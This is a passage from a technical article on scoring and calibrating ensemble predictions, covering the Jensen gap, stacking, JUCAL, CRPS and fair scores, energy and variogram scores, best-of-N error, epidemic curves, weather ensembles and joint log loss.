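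The left-hand side is the log loss of the averaged prediction, and the right-hand side is the members' mean log loss. The inequality holds at every input, so it also holds over any test set.

The guarantee does not extend to each member. In the example, A and B both score better than the average, and the best member may also do so over a whole test set. With M members, the averaged probability is at least 1/M of any member's probability, so the average's log loss can exceed the best member's by at most ln M, which is 1.10 for three members.

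The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the Jensen gap, here 0.973 − 0.629 = 0.344:

gap = (1/M) Σ ln [p̄(y) / p_m(y)]

The gap measures how much the members disagree about the probability of the true class. It is zero only if they all give that class the same probability, and it grows as the ratios between their probabilities move further from 1. Fredsgaard and Schmidt call the gap the ambiguity term, and write the ensemble's loss as the members' mean loss minus this term.

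With the Brier score, the gap is the members' mean squared distance from the average. In a two-class version of the example, the members' mean Brier score is 0.653 and the average's is 0.436, a gap of 0.218. If the other class had occurred, the scores would have been 0.787 and 0.569, again a gap of 0.218.

The Jensen gap in log loss is related to mutual information but differs from it, so an evaluator should not report one as the other. Hofman and colleagues show that mutual information equals the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members from the average. This is the extra log loss expected from reporting the average when a member's prediction is the true distribution. The Jensen gap is the extra log loss expected from using a random member instead of the average. In the two-class example, mutual information is 0.250, while the gap is 0.344 or 0.346 depending on which class occurs.

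### What a large gap is worth

Jensen's inequality guarantees a gap for any members that differ, whatever made them differ. A large gap is therefore not evidence that the members disagree more on the inputs where the average is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose we take one network that gives the true class a probability of 0.533, make three copies, and randomly perturb their outputs until they give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The average is still 0.533 and its log loss is still 0.629. The gap between the members' average loss and the loss of the averaged prediction has risen from zero to 0.344, but only because the members have become worse. With the Brier score, the gap does not depend on the labels at all, so shuffling every label in the test set would leave it unchanged.

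This can happen in practice. Fredsgaard and Schmidt mention "learner collusion", which Jeffares and colleagues described in 2023, where members trained together become more diverse without improving the ensemble on new data. But when all the members share an error, the gap is close to zero, even though a warning would be most useful then.

The spread of a deep ensemble also leaves out the effect of the training sample. To measure how much this matters, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) splits the mutual information among networks into a part due to random seeds and a part due to the training sample. Jain and Bates trained a whole ensemble on each of many reweighted versions of the training set. A standard deep ensemble captured the seed part closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 across four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the sample part was only about 11%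 as large as the seed part, and Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty. However, the figure was highest, at 66%, on the smallest dataset, a set of 900 skin lesion images, where missing knowledge is a particular concern.

The gap is useful in training. Developers often tune a single network and then train M copies with the same settings. This minimises the members' mean loss, but the ensemble's loss also depends on the gap, so networks trained for slightly too long may each score worse and still form a better ensemble. On image, graph, table and text tasks, Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared tuning for the ensemble's loss with tuning each member alone. Tuning for the ensemble generally matched or improved performance, with the clearest benefits for deciding when to stop training and choosing the temperature.

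### Unequal weights

So far every member has had a weight of 1/M. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose the weights by how well the combined prediction performs. Their method, stacking, finds the weights w_m, none of them negative and all summing to 1, that maximise

(1/n) Σ_i ln [Σ_m w_m p_m(y_i | data without i)]

Each model predicts outcome i after learning from the other n − 1, so memorising the data doesn't improve its score. Fitting every model n times would take too long, so Yao and colleagues approximate these predictions by reweighting posterior draws from a single fit of each model. With neural networks, an evaluator can use a held-out set instead.

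Stacking is a proposed replacement for the kind of Bayesian model averaging that combines several models and weights each by its posterior probability. If none of the models is true, nearly all the posterior weight goes to one of them as data accumulate. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, and the only candidate models give heads a probability of 0.8 or 0.3. The data favour the second model by about 800,000 to 1, so the posterior average is almost exactly 0.3. Stacking gives the first model a weight of 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the combined prediction is 0.5.

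There is no obvious reason to weight networks unequally when they differ only in their random seed, and weights fitted to a small held-out set may mostly reflect noise. Stacking should help more when the members differ in architecture or training data. It still uses the same weights for every input, so a stacked prediction is an average that doesn't account for how much the members disagree about a particular input.

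### Calibrating before or after averaging

In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that a linear pool (a weighted average) of distinct calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated.

For example, let two doctors each check for a different sign of a disease. Each sign is present in half of all patients, independently of the other. The disease affects 90% of patients with both signs, 50% of those with one, and 10% of those with neither. A doctor who finds a sign should give a probability of 0.7, halfway between 0.9 and 0.5, and a doctor who finds none should give 0.3. Both doctors are then calibrated, but their average is not:

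| Signs present | Doctors' probabilities | Average | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

When the doctors agree, the average is too close to 0.5, because two independent pieces of evidence that point the same way should move the probability further than one does. Its expected log loss is still lower than each doctor's, at 0.567 compared with 0.611. A correction that turned 0.7 into 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.1 would lower it to 0.509, the best possible for anyone who knew both signs. The average is uncalibrated, but it loses no information about the disease, since its three values identify the three kinds of patient.

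Ranjan and Gneiting's own correction passes the averaged probability through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 with a shape set by two parameters. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that if the two parameters are equal and at least 1, the curve raises probabilities that are above 0.5 and lowers those that are below it. With both parameters set to 5, it maps the doctors' 0.7 to 0.90 and their 0.3 to 0.10.

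In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan show that averaging different calibrated forecasts always produces an underconfident one. Their argument uses the value of a forecast's cumulative distribution function at the outcome. If the forecast is calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. If it is underconfident, too many outcomes land near its middle and the variance is smaller. The value for an averaged forecast is the average of its members' values, and averaging values that are not perfectly correlated reduces their variance, so the averaged forecast is underconfident. The argument covers yes-or-no outcomes as well as numerical ones. In a numerical example from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), an average of three forecasts has an expected variance of about 4.2, but the expected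 squared error of its mean is only about 2.8.

Forecasters of numerical quantities can average quantiles instead of probabilities, which *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes as sharper. In the three-forecast example, this reduces the expected variance to 3.5, which is still too high.

Gneiting and Ranjan's result also helps explain why averaging works so well in practice. Individual models are often overconfident, and averaging offsets this by making predictions less confident. If a developer calibrates each member before averaging, there is no overconfidence left to offset, and the ensemble may end up underconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt cite a 2021 paper by Wu and Gales that found this effect.

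The remedy is to choose the temperature that minimizes the loss of the averaged prediction. A developer can apply one shared temperature to all the members before averaging, or apply a temperature to the average afterwards. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that the two performed about equally well, but only a temperature applied before averaging can change which class ranks first. For example, if three members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.517 and that class ranks first. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to each member changes the probabilities to 0.997, 0.155 and 0.155, which lowers the average to 0.436, so the other class ranks first.

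### JUCAL and the spread

JUCAL adds a second fitted number that controls the spread. Let z_m be member m's logits at an input and z̄ the mean of the members' logits. The method replaces each member's logits with

[(1 − c₂) z̄ + c₂ z_m] / c₁

then converts them to probabilities and averages as usual. Here c₁ is a shared temperature, and c₂ stretches or shrinks the members' distances from their mean. Heiss and colleagues choose the pair that gives the averaged prediction the lowest log loss on held-out data, with one label per input. They describe c₁ as mainly adjusting aleatoric uncertainty and c₂ as mainly adjusting epistemic uncertainty, though each affects both.

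Suppose an ensemble's two members both predict 0.9 for one input, but predict 0.99 and 0.81 for another. The averaged prediction is 0.9 in both cases, so applying a temperature to the average changes both by the same amount. JUCAL with c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 2 raises the first prediction to 0.94 and lowers the second to 0.73. Fitting will favour settings like these if disagreement tends to accompany error on the held-out data.

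The main experiments used predictions from language models that other researchers had already fine-tuned on six text classification tasks. Each task had a full version and a small one with a tenth of the data. For each ensemble, a greedy procedure picked models one at a time, always adding the one that most reduced the validation log loss. It could pick the same model again, so the average already had something like stacked weights. JUCAL and the single temperature then worked with the same ensemble and the same validation labels. Their test log losses with 50 members were:

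| Task | Full: one temperature on the average | Full: JUCAL | Small: one temperature on the average | Small: JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.0331 | 0.0288 | 0.0346 | 0.0305 |
| News | 0.1510 | 0.1423 | 0.1964 | 0.1899 |
| SST-2 | 0.1130 | 0.1090 | 0.1320 | 0.1309 |
| SetFit | 0.5309 | 0.4972 | 0.3594 | 0.3480 |
| Tweet | 0.4758 | 0.4680 | 0.4979 | 0.4979 |
| IMDB | 0.1042 | 0.0983 | 0.1255 | 0.1257 |

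JUCAL reduced the loss on all six full tasks, by between 2% and 13%. On the small versions, it left the loss unchanged for Tweet and increased it very slightly for IMDB. Heiss and colleagues stress that JUCAL with 5 members can beat a temperature-scaled average of 50, which would cut the computation needed for predictions to about a tenth. In their log loss tables, it does so in 5 of the 12 cases, only one of which is a small version.

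These gains alone do not prove that the average discards information about the label. A single temperature is a rigid correction, and a more flexible one applied to the average, such as the beta curve, might have closed part of the difference. A cleaner test is to compare how well the methods rank the inputs. In a two-class task, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random positive example receives a higher predicted probability than a random negative one. Any correction that keeps the averaged predictions in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged.

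The task in both SST-2 and IMDB is to classify reviews as positive or negative. On the full datasets, JUCAL raised the AUROC from 0.9898 to 0.9917 for SST-2 and from 0.9911 to 0.9930 for IMDB, and the 95% intervals do not overlap in either case. The members' predictions therefore contained a small amount of information about the label that the plain average had lost. On the small versions, the gain was 0.0007 for SST-2 and zero for IMDB.

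Averaging may discard information other than the amount of disagreement. Heiss and colleagues also tested a single shared temperature applied before averaging, which is JUCAL with c₂ fixed at 1. It too improved the AUROC and came second overall on most measures, although its expected calibration error was among the worst. With c₂ fixed at 0, JUCAL would ignore the spread and average the logits instead of the probabilities. To find out what the spread contributes, an evaluator should fit full JUCAL and these two restricted versions on the same held-out data and compare their losses input by input. If averaging the logits does as well as full JUCAL, switching to that average would be enough.

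## Scoring samples of numerical outcomes, maps and curves

For a numerical outcome, an ensemble often delivers its prediction as a list of sampled values. Four networks that produce 14 samples each give 56 possible temperatures for tomorrow. Pooling the 56 values preserves the averaged prediction, which is a mixture of the four networks' distributions. Taking their mean leaves a single temperature with no spread at all. That step discards much more than averaging class probabilities does, and whether it helps or hurts the score depends on the metric. (Weather forecasters call each simulated future a "member". Here a member is still a network, and a simulated future is a sample.)

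### An average that never occurs

Suppose an outcome is either 0 or 4, with equal chance. The mean is 2, which never occurs. A forecast of 2 always has a squared error of 4. A random draw from the true distribution has a squared error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, so its average is 8. The draw does worse because its own variance adds to the variance of the outcome.

Squared error therefore rewards averaging, even when the average is not a possible outcome. In *MDN-VJEPA*, Huang (2026) gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or right. The mean of the two routes runs through the obstacle. Weather models trained on squared error have a similar problem. Their maps get blurrier the further ahead they forecast, as Cheon (2026) notes in *Sonny-ENS*.

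The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole set of samples. At every threshold, it takes the squared gap between the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below the threshold and what happened (1 or 0), and it adds up these gaps over all thresholds. For N samples x_i and an outcome y, this equals

CRPS = (1/N) Σ_i |x_i − y| − (1/(2N²)) Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j|

The first term is the samples' mean distance from the outcome. The second is half their mean distance from one another, and it offsets the penalty for spreading them out. Without it, a forecaster would score best by putting every sample at the median. For a single value, the second term is zero and CRPS is the absolute error.

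| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| The mean, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| One random draw | 8 | 2 |
| The samples 0 and 4 | 8 (mean of the two) | 1 |

A single forecast can get a better (lower) CRPS than a set of samples. If the outcome were 2 every time, the samples 0 and 4 would score 1, while the single forecast 2 would score 0.

The single value in the comparison should also be the median, which minimises expected absolute error, rather than the mean, which minimises expected squared error. In the example, every value from 0 to 4 is a median, so 2 is as good as any. If the outcome is instead 0 with a probability of 0.7 and 10 with a probability of 0.3, the median is 0 and the mean is 3. The true distribution then has an expected CRPS of 2.1, while the expected absolute error is 3 for the median and 4.2 for the mean. Using the mean would make the distribution's advantage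 look more than twice as large as it is.

### Correcting for a small number of samples

A few samples represent a distribution only roughly, and the plain formula penalises them for it. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, examines a correction that divides by N − 1 where the plain score divides by N:

fair CRPS = (1/N) Σ_i |x_i − y| − (1/(2N(N − 1))) Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j|

If the samples are 0 and 4 and the outcome is 1, the samples' mean distance from the outcome is 2. The plain score subtracts 1 from this distance, giving 1, while the fair score subtracts 2, giving 0. A single forecast of 2, the mean of the samples, has an error of 1, so it ties with the samples on the plain score and does worse on the fair score.

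The fair score can be 0 even when neither sample was right, because it is unbiased only as an average over many cases. Suppose again that 0 and 4 are equally likely, and that a model draws two independent samples from this distribution for each case. Half the time the two samples are equal, and both scores average 2. The other half of the time the samples are 0 and 4, so the plain score is 1 and the fair score is 0. Overall, the plain score averages 1.5 and the fair score averages 1, which is the expected CRPS of the true distribution. No single case has a fair score of 1, so the fair score of one forecast is not meaningful on its own.

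The bias in the plain score favours overconfidence. Ferro calculated which spread minimises the expected plain CRPS when the outcome follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best standard deviation for the samples is 0.38 with two samples, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. The expected fair score is best at a standard deviation of 1 with two or more samples. In practice, the difference can be small. For two seasonal rainfall forecasts that Ferro compared, the correction lowered the scores by about 5% and did not change which forecast scored better.

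The choice between the plain and fair versions depends on whether the evaluator wants to judge the samples or the distribution behind them. *Ensemble forecasts*, the documentation of the software library scoringrules, uses the plain version by default because users usually have to make decisions from the samples alone. The fair version suits judging the distribution, and *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) recommends such corrections for that purpose and for comparing ensembles of different sizes.

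### Samples that are not independent

The fair score is valid only if the samples behave like independent draws. A model that outputs −100 and 100 for every case, when the outcome is always 0 or 4, has a fair score of 0 every time, which is better than the true distribution's average of 1. Its plain score is 50. With two samples, the fair score is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are.

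Trained systems can exploit this too. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studied methods that correct a weather model's samples after it has run. Some adjust each sample using information about all the others, which makes the samples depend on one another. Roberts derived how far a simple method of this kind would stretch samples that were already reliable. If the predictable signal and the noise have equal variance, minimising the fair score multiplies the samples' distances from their mean by about 2.4 with three samples and 1.3 with nine. Minimising the plain score with three samples multiplies them by 0.97. Roberts then built a network that corrects each sample without using the others. For weekly temperature forecasts, it maintained or improved reliability whether training used three samples or nine.

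Some evaluators avoid the fair score for this reason. GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, starts its forecasts from a limited set of estimates of the current weather and has to reuse them to produce more samples, so *GenCast* (2023) reports the plain score. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares an ensemble of 200 dependent samples with a benchmark of 10. The paper replaces the 200 samples with 10 of their quantiles and uses the plain score for both. Both ensembles then have 10 values, but the larger one still has an advantage because quantiles are more evenly placed than random draws. In the 0-or-4 example, two quantiles would always be 0 and 4, with a plain score of 1, whereas two random draws average 1.5. Choosing 10 of the 200 samples at random would be fairer.

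### Outcomes with several parts

A forecast of a map or curve contains many numbers. Averaging CRPS over locations or dates scores each number separately and ignores how they are related. Suppose two towns each get 0 or 4 millimetres of rain with equal chance, and always get the same amount. Three forecasts all give each town the correct chances, but only the first correctly has the amounts match. The second treats the towns as independent, and the third has rain in exactly one of them. All three have a CRPS of 1 for each town.

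The energy score distinguishes them. It has the same formula as CRPS, but x_i and y are now lists of numbers, and the straight-line distance between two lists replaces the absolute difference. It is strictly proper for the joint distribution. The variogram score compares differences between parts instead. For two parts a and b, it is

(mean over samples of |x_a − x_b|^p − |y_a − y_b|^p)²

summed over pairs of parts, with p chosen by the evaluator. The table uses p = 1 and treats each forecast as a full distribution:

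| Forecast for the two towns | Mean CRPS per town | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount in both (true) | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Independent | 1 | 1.71 | 4 |
| Rain in exactly one | 1 | 2.59 | 16 |
| The mean, 2 in both | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |

The variogram score separates the first three forecasts most clearly, but it gives the mean a perfect score. It would do the same for a forecast of 100 millimetres in both towns, because it depends only on differences. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) therefore uses it only as a supplement to the energy score when comparing simulated and recorded driving. It rejects log loss because that would require a reliable probability density for whole trajectories. (For class labels, which have no such densities to estimate, joint log loss is available.)

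The energy score can barely penalize a forecast for missing dependence when the outcome has many parts. If 100 towns form 50 matching pairs, with no link between pairs, a forecast that treats all 100 as independent misses the link within every pair. Yet its expected energy score is 14.12, compared with 14.11 for the truth. This difference is about 0.1%, compared with 21% when there is only one pair. Strict propriety guarantees only that the truth scores best in expectation, and noise in a real test set could easily hide a difference this small.

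A practical remedy is to score the quantities users need. For example, if flooding depends on total rainfall, the evaluator can add up the rain within each sample and calculate the CRPS of the totals.

### Rank histograms and the ratio of spread to error

Forecasters also use two checks that require many cases. For a rank histogram, the evaluator sorts the samples for each case and records where the outcome falls among them. With nine samples, there are ten positions. If the outcome behaves like another draw from the same distribution, each position should occur equally often. If the outcome lands below or above all nine samples in much more than 20% of cases, the samples are too close together. If it lands mostly in the middle, they are too far apart.

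A flat histogram, like calibration, does not show that a forecast is useful, because forecasting the long-run temperature distribution for that date every year would also produce one. Separate histograms for each town cannot show whether the forecasts capture how the towns' temperatures vary together. As Ferro points out, a histogram also does not score individual forecasts.

The other check compares the samples' spread with the error of their mean. In the form that Roberts uses, the ratio is

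√[(N + 1)/(N − 1)] × √[mean variance of the samples / mean squared error of their mean]

The first factor corrects for the number of samples. Without it, even a perfect ensemble of ten samples would have a ratio of 0.90 instead of 1. A ratio below 1 indicates that the samples are too close together on average, and a ratio above 1 that they are too far apart.

Errors in different situations can cancel. Suppose the mean's squared error averages 1 on both calm and stormy days, but a large ensemble's variance is 1.5 on calm days and 0.5 on stormy ones. The overall ratio is 1, although the forecast is underconfident on calm days and overconfident on stormy ones. Roberts therefore treats a ratio of 1 as necessary but not sufficient for reliability. Computing the ratio separately for each kind of day would reveal the problem.

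### Best-of-N error

Researchers who predict the paths of cars, pedestrians and aircraft often score only the closest of a model's several guesses. The usual measure averages each guessed path's distance from the true path over time and keeps the smallest average.

*FlowATC* (2026), a paper on predicting aircraft trajectories, argues for best-of-N error. An aircraft may turn left, turn right, continue or enter a holding pattern, and its past positions may not reveal which. A metric for a single path penalises a model that covers several possibilities, even if one of its samples is nearly right. Best-of-N error measures whether at least one sample is close to the path the aircraft took. It suits a user who can recognise the right answer in a shortlist, or a planner who will prepare for every path on it.

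The measure ignores how probable the model said each path was. In the 0-or-4 example, guessing both values always gives a best-of-two error of 0, whether the probability of 4 is 50% or 1%. Scattered guesses cost nothing as long as one lands close to the outcome. (Scores based on the closest member's probability vector have a similar weakness.)

The problem remains if the guesses have to be random draws. Let 4 occur with a probability of 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and let the model draw N independent guesses, each of which is 4 with a probability of q. The expected error is

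0.4(1 − q)^N + 3.6q^N

because the model errs only if all the guesses are 0 and the outcome is 4, or the reverse. With two guesses, the best q happens to be the true value, 0.1. With five it is 0.37, and with twenty it is 0.47. A model with five guesses can reduce its expected error from 0.236 to 0.065 by claiming that a 10% event has a 37% chance. The same false claim would raise its expected CRPS from 0.36 to 0.64. Best-of-N error is therefore not a proper score, and the incentive to exaggerate rare outcomes grows with N.

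FlowATC reports the error for 1, 5 and 20 guesses, which at least shows how much of the performance comes from having many attempts. The survey *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes a measure that summarises the error over all numbers of guesses. In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026), the model supplies a predictive distribution, and a separate rule picks the guesses that suit the metric. The guesses can then be as scattered as the metric favours without distorting the predicted probabilities.

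To compare a set of predicted paths with a single path, an evaluator can report two scores. *Branch-JEPA* (2026) applies the energy score to all the predicted paths with their probabilities, and separately measures the error of the path with the highest predicted probability. It warns that a model with only one path can have a lower point error but a worse energy score than a model with several, so neither score can replace the other.

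### Epidemic curves

During the COVID-19 pandemic, modellers simulated hundreds of possible epidemics and usually published the median and a percentile band for each date. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, showed that these summaries understate the height of the peaks.

Suppose ten simulated epidemics each cause 100 hospital admissions on one day and none on the others, and each peaks on a different day. On each of those ten days, the mean is 10 admissions and the 75th percentile is 0. Every simulation peaks at 100, but a hospital planner who saw only these daily summaries would not know that.

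Juul and colleagues illustrated the effect with an imaginary island of one million people. They simulated the same epidemic many times, changing only the starting date. The daily summaries suggested a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infected people, but every curve peaked above 4,000.

They then examined simulations from the Danish COVID-19 forecasting effort, in which some of them had taken part. One ensemble had 500 curves of daily hospital admissions from May to October 2020, simulated on the assumption that Danes would stop social distancing. Of these curves, 67% peaked above the ensemble's 75th percentile for the day of their peak. The share was 54% under a moderate assumption and 38% under the most favourable one.

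If the curves never crossed, exactly a quarter of the peaks would lie above that percentile. When curves do cross, we expect more than a quarter to lie above it, because a peak is a curve's highest point. The percentiles still correctly describe the simulated admissions on any one date, but it is a mistake to read the top of the band as a likely maximum for the whole epidemic.

Juul and colleagues propose summaries that treat each curve as a whole. In one version, they draw 50 curves at random, mark the area between the lowest and the highest, and give a point to every curve that stays inside it throughout. After 100 repetitions, they shade the area spanned by the half of the curves with the most points. A planner can instead count how many curves contain a particular event. In the Danish worst-case ensemble, fewer than 1% of curves had 40 consecutive days with at least 400 admissions each.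 This count has a precise meaning, but the shaded area depends on how one ranks the curves, and Juul and colleagues leave open which ranking is best.

Their study compares summaries with simulations, not with the epidemic that followed, so it shows that daily summaries lose information about peaks but not that the simulated peaks were accurate. To test their accuracy, an evaluator would take the maximum of each simulated curve and calculate the CRPS of those maxima against the recorded peak. *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts* lists other features that can be scored in the same way, such as the number of cases at the start of the season and the total number of people infected. Each epidemic has only one recorded peak, so a meaningful test needs many regions or seasons.

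### Machine-learned weather forecasts

Weather forecasting provides far more outcomes. Cheon's Sonny-ENS, released in November 2026, consists of three networks that each produce 17 samples by randomly switching off some of their internal units. On 19 July 2022, temperatures in England passed 40 °C for the first time on record. Five days ahead, the mean of the 51 samples put the temperature over England and northern France 7.7 degrees above normal, compared with the actual 9.35. The samples ranged from 4.1 to 12.1, so the ensemble's range included the actual value even though its mean was too low. One event is not enough to tell whether that range was too wide or too narrow.

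Over all of 2022, the ratio of spread to error averaged 0.99. Cheon also compared Sonny-ENS with ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Sonny-ENS had the lower CRPS for 96% of 570 combinations of variable and forecast length, and its mean CRPS over the first ten days was 8.3% lower. But Sonny-ENS started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also served as the truth, whereas ENS started from the estimates available at the time. Starting Sonny-ENS from ECMWF's operational estimate raised its CRPS by 9% to 14% for the first day, but by less than 1.5% after day ten.

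Sonny-ENS and several of its competitors train on CRPS at each location separately. This loss does not measure how locations are related, so a model could minimise it and still produce impossible maps. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns of this and reports that models trained on CRPS tend to produce too little fine detail.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* tested whether it happens. Its model, FGN, trained on the fair CRPS of two samples at each location. The researchers compared 56 samples from FGN with 56 from GenCast, which had trained on whole maps, using weather from 2023. They switched to the plain CRPS for the evaluation because they took exactly 14 samples from each of FGN's four networks, so the samples were not fully independent. The table shows how much lower FGN's CRPS was on average:

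| Quantity scored | FGN's improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Each variable at each location | 6.5% |
| Averages over regions | 8.7% |
| Maxima over regions | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, calculated from two wind components | 4.8% |
| Difference between two pressure-level heights | 7.8% |

The regions were between 120 and 3,828 kilometres across. FGN also predicted the mean tracks of tropical cyclones about as accurately three days ahead as GenCast did two days ahead, although its shorter time steps may explain part of that gain.

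The researchers suggest that FGN's design forces its maps to be coherent. Each forecast step has 87 million output values, but all its randomness comes from 32 random numbers that affect every location. This makes it difficult for the network to vary the weather at one location independently of its neighbours, and learning how they vary together may be the easiest way to reduce the loss.

These results show that training on separate locations can produce good joint forecasts, but the comparison does not separate the effect of capturing links between locations from the effect of better forecasts at each location, which would also improve regional averages. An evaluator could separate the two by shuffling the order of the samples independently at each location. This would remove the links between locations but leave the CRPS at each location unchanged. The resulting rise in the CRPS of the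 regional averages would measure how much the links had contributed.

Scores can also miss visible faults. Some of FGN's humidity maps contained a faint honeycomb pattern that matched the network's internal grid. During development, one of FGN's trained networks produced unstable forecasts, and the researchers replaced it after detecting the problem from the power spectrum, which measures how much a map varies at each distance scale. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) examines a single sample up to 60 days ahead and finds no visible blurring. Inspecting a sample this way can expose a gross failure, but one realistic map does not show that a model produces the right variety of maps.

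Training on the energy score does not solve the problem of fine detail. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) trained otherwise identical models on CRPS, on an energy score for the whole globe and on energy scores for small neighbourhoods. In forecasts for 2022 with eight samples each, the three models had similar CRPS outside the tropics. In the tropics, the model trained on neighbourhood energy scores did best, and the one trained on the global energy score did somewhat worse than the other two. Evaluating the models with either energy score instead of CRPS led to the same conclusions.

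In a second experiment with twelve smaller models, Lang and colleagues compared the power spectra of the forecasts with those of the actual weather. Both CRPS and the global energy score controlled small-scale variation poorly. Splitting each map into coarse and fine components and scoring them separately made the forecasts much more realistic. The weight the loss gave each scale mattered at least as much as the method of separating the scales. Larger models trained for longer might behave differently, but an evaluator who needs realistic local detail should check the spectra of individual samples as well as their scores, because averaging the maps first would smooth that detail away.

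## Scoring predictions for several inputs together

Classifiers can be tested in a similar way to the rainfall forecasts for two towns, using only the labels already in the test set. The evaluator groups the test inputs into batches and scores the probability that the ensemble gives to all the labels in a batch together. Averaging at each input separately loses the links between predictions for different inputs, and this score can detect that loss.

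### Joint log loss

For a batch of τ inputs x₁, …, x_τ with labels y₁, …, y_τ, the joint log loss is

−ln [(1/M) Σ_m Π_i p_m(y_i|x_i)]

The quantity in square brackets is the joint prediction from the ventilator example, extended to τ inputs. Using the averaged predictions instead means averaging before multiplying:

−ln Π_i [(1/M) Σ_m p_m(y_i|x_i)]

This second quantity is the sum of the ordinary log losses. The two are equal for a batch of one.

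Suppose two photographs show the same animal. In a two-member ensemble, one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for both photographs, and the other gives it 0.1 for both. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for each photograph.

| Labels | Joint probability | Joint log loss | Log loss of the averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and cat | 0.41 | 0.892 | 1.386 |
| Cat and dog | 0.09 | 2.408 | 1.386 |

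When the members disagree, the joint loss is lower than the averaged loss if the labels match and higher if they differ. The averaged loss minus the joint loss is the total correlation, which here is 0.494 for matching labels and −1.022 for different ones. The Jensen gap, however, is positive whenever the members disagree about the true class.

The joint log loss also equals the total log loss of a model that predicts labels one at a time and updates after each one. Before any label arrives, the ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 0.5. If the first label is "cat", updating by Bayes' theorem changes the members' weights from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of "cat" for the second photograph becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the joint probability is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference*,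 therefore recommend the ordinary log loss for a model that stays fixed after training and the joint log loss for one that updates on new labels.

Evaluators can run the same comparison on several outcomes at one input. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) forecasts several weather variables at each station. Removing the correlations while keeping each variable's variance raised the joint log loss by 2.3 to 4.6 per station. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) forecasts several aspects of a person's behaviour. Removing the links between them left the mean CRPS unchanged but raised the energy score from 0.309 to 0.316.

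### Coins and films

Wen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forecasters and a coin. The first believes that every toss lands heads with a probability of 2/3. The second believes that the coin either always lands heads, with a probability of 2/3, or always lands tails. An ensemble of three could hold either belief: all three members at 2/3, or two at 1 and one at 0. Both forecasters give heads a probability of 2/3 on any single toss, but they disagree about two tosses:

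| Outcome of two tosses | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Heads, tails | 2/9 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 2/9 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 1/9 | 1/3 |

Tests on single tosses cannot tell the two forecasters apart. On pairs of tosses, the expected joint log loss is 0.637 for the second forecaster and 1.273 for the first if the second is right about how coins are made. If the first is right, a pair will eventually contain one head and one tail, and the second will incur an infinite loss. The evaluator needs many coins to learn which forecaster is right, because a single coin that keeps landing heads is compatible with both beliefs.

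Their second example is a service that recommends two films to a new viewer and succeeds if the viewer enjoys at least one. The viewer belongs to one of two equally likely types:

| Film | Type 1 enjoys it | Type 2 enjoys it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the highest averages, but a user of either type has a 13% chance of disliking both. Films 1 and 2 are almost certain to include one the user enjoys, because each type enjoys one of them. A service that treated the averages as independent would put the chance of success at about 0.85 for films 3 and 4 and 0.75 for films 1 and 2, so it would wrongly choose films 3 and 4. That pair would be the right choice if the service earned a reward for every film enjoyed, as in top-k selection.

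### From joint error to the cost of a decision

Wen and colleagues prove that a small error in the joint prediction causes only a small loss in expected reward. Let d be the expected extra joint log loss from using the ensemble's joint prediction instead of the exact Bayesian one. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the outcomes in the batch. Then a user who takes the best action according to the ensemble loses at most √(2d) in expected reward compared with using the exact Bayesian prediction.

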